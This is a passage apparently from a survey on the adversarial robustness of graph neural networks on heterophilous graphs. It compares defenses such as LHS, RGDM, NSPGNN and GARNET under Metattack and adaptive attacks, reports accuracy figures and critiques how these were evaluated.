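LHS still relies on premise 3, since it assumes that features reveal which nodes belong together, but it doesn't assume that the given edges join those nodes. If the features clearly distinguish the classes, LHS could preserve accuracy even on a graph where every genuine edge joins different classes. If the features are uninformative, the hidden graph will be too.

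Qiu and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of GNNs to a shift in node-level heterophily, the share of a node's neighbors that belong to other classes. On Squirrel, this share was higher in attacked data than in the training data, and larger shifts accompanied larger losses of accuracy. However, one of their three attacks deliberately links nodes of different classes with a probability of 0.9, which weakens this evidence. Heterophily also doesn't always increase under attack. Zhu, Ai and colleagues found that homophily rose on attacked Squirrel, and Zhu and colleagues showed that on heterophilous graphs the direction of the shift depends on the nodes' degrees.

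LHS was the most accurate of the six models tested under a poisoning attack on Squirrel, Chameleon and Actor, at every budget up to 25%. It beat Pro-GNN by as much as 20 points. The evasion results are harder to interpret because LHS scored higher on Squirrel under the two evasion attacks (68.8% and 62.1%) than without an attack (60.3%). An attack shouldn't make a model more accurate, so the clean and attacked figures probably come from test sets of different difficulty. They can still be used to compare models under the same attack, but not to measure how much accuracy each model lost.

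LHS can be combined with RGDM, the method by Wang and colleagues that adds generated nodes and edges to the graph before training the classifier. While learning to generate nodes, RGDM uses a learned mask to select edges based on the features of the two nodes they connect. Unlike a pruning rule, the mask doesn't have to favor edges between similar nodes. It affects only the generator, and all of the attacker's edges remain in the classifier's training graph.

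| Accuracy (%) under Metattack | Clean | 15% of edges | 25% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, LHS | 72.31 | 71.87 | 70.03 |
| Chameleon, LHS with RGDM | 74.02 | 72.98 | 72.41 |
| Actor, LHS | 38.87 | 36.79 | 35.37 |
| Actor, LHS with RGDM | 41.80 | 39.01 | 37.90 |

RGDM improved accuracy in every case, with gains of 2.38 points on Chameleon and 2.53 on Actor at the largest attack budget. But much of this is a general improvement rather than added robustness. On Actor, the gain was larger on the clean graph, at 2.93 points, so the attack reduced accuracy slightly more with RGDM than without it. Wang and colleagues also warn that their penalty on weak patterns could discard information about labels on a heterophilous graph, so they choose its strength by cross-validation.

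LHS lost only 2.3 points on Chameleon. This is surprising because its clean accuracy is about 18 points above the MLP's in earlier experiments, which suggests that it relies considerably on the given edges. LHS may be very robust, or Metattack may have chosen edges that do little damage to a model so different from its surrogate.

### Attacks on the comparison itself

An attacker who changes edges cannot change a node's own features, but does change the average of its neighbors' features and its structural role. A defense that compares neighborhoods or structural roles therefore relies on data that the attacker partly controls. GCN-Jaccard does not have this disadvantage, because its scores for existing pairs of nodes stay the same however many edges the attacker adds.

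Suppose everyone in a larger dating network has three links, with the same features as before. An attacker deletes one man's links to two women and adds links to two men, which changes his neighbor sum from (0, 3) to (2, 1). His similarity is then 0.89 to women, 0.71 to the two men he gained as neighbors, and 0.45 to other men. NSPGNN would link him to women in its nearest-neighbor graph, and the two-step sums shift in the same direction. Four changes were enough, but a node with 80 links would need far more. The separate path for a node's own features may also limit the damage.

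An attacker could search for such changes by adding neighbor similarity to the attack's objective. In their 2020 reply to the reviewers, Zhang and Zitnik tried the equivalent attack on the feature version of GNNGuard by biasing Metattack toward edges between similar nodes. With a 20% budget on Cora, GNNGuard reached 71.4% and the undefended model 65.3%. Mujkanovic and colleagues later did much more damage with attacks that used full knowledge of the defense, so adding a similarity term is only a first test of robustness. Zhu, Ai and colleagues tested NSPGNN against Metattack and Minmax, neither of which accounts for neighbor similarity.

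Deng and colleagues gave GARNET a somewhat harder test. Its nearest-neighbor step is difficult to attack directly because it has no useful gradient, so they used the attack by Entezari and colleagues that disturbs strong patterns. On Cora, GARNET scored 77.7%, compared with 74.8% for an undefended GPR-GNN and 26.0% for SVD filtering. This is encouraging, but the attack was designed to defeat SVD filtering. The lack of a gradient is also weak protection, because an attacker could replace the step with a smooth approximation or compute the attack on another model.

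*When Witnesses Defend* (2024) gives the attacker more knowledge. Its defense adds features that describe the shape of the graph, and the attacker knows the model and these features on the clean graph. The defense outperformed its baselines under both evasion and poisoning, in a single run with 20% of edges changed. In the evasion test, the defender recomputed the features only after the attack. The attack therefore seems to have treated them as fixed, and the test doesn't show what would happen if the attacker chose edges to distort the features.

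RGDM's adaptive tests come closest to this. In one version, the attacker follows gradients through a smooth approximation of the edge mask. On Cora, RGDM combined with SG-GSR, an existing defense, fell from 79.1% under ordinary Metattack to 76.9%, still above the 74.5% for SG-GSR alone. Results were similar on Citeseer, Polblogs and Pubmed, but Wang and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on Chameleon or Actor.
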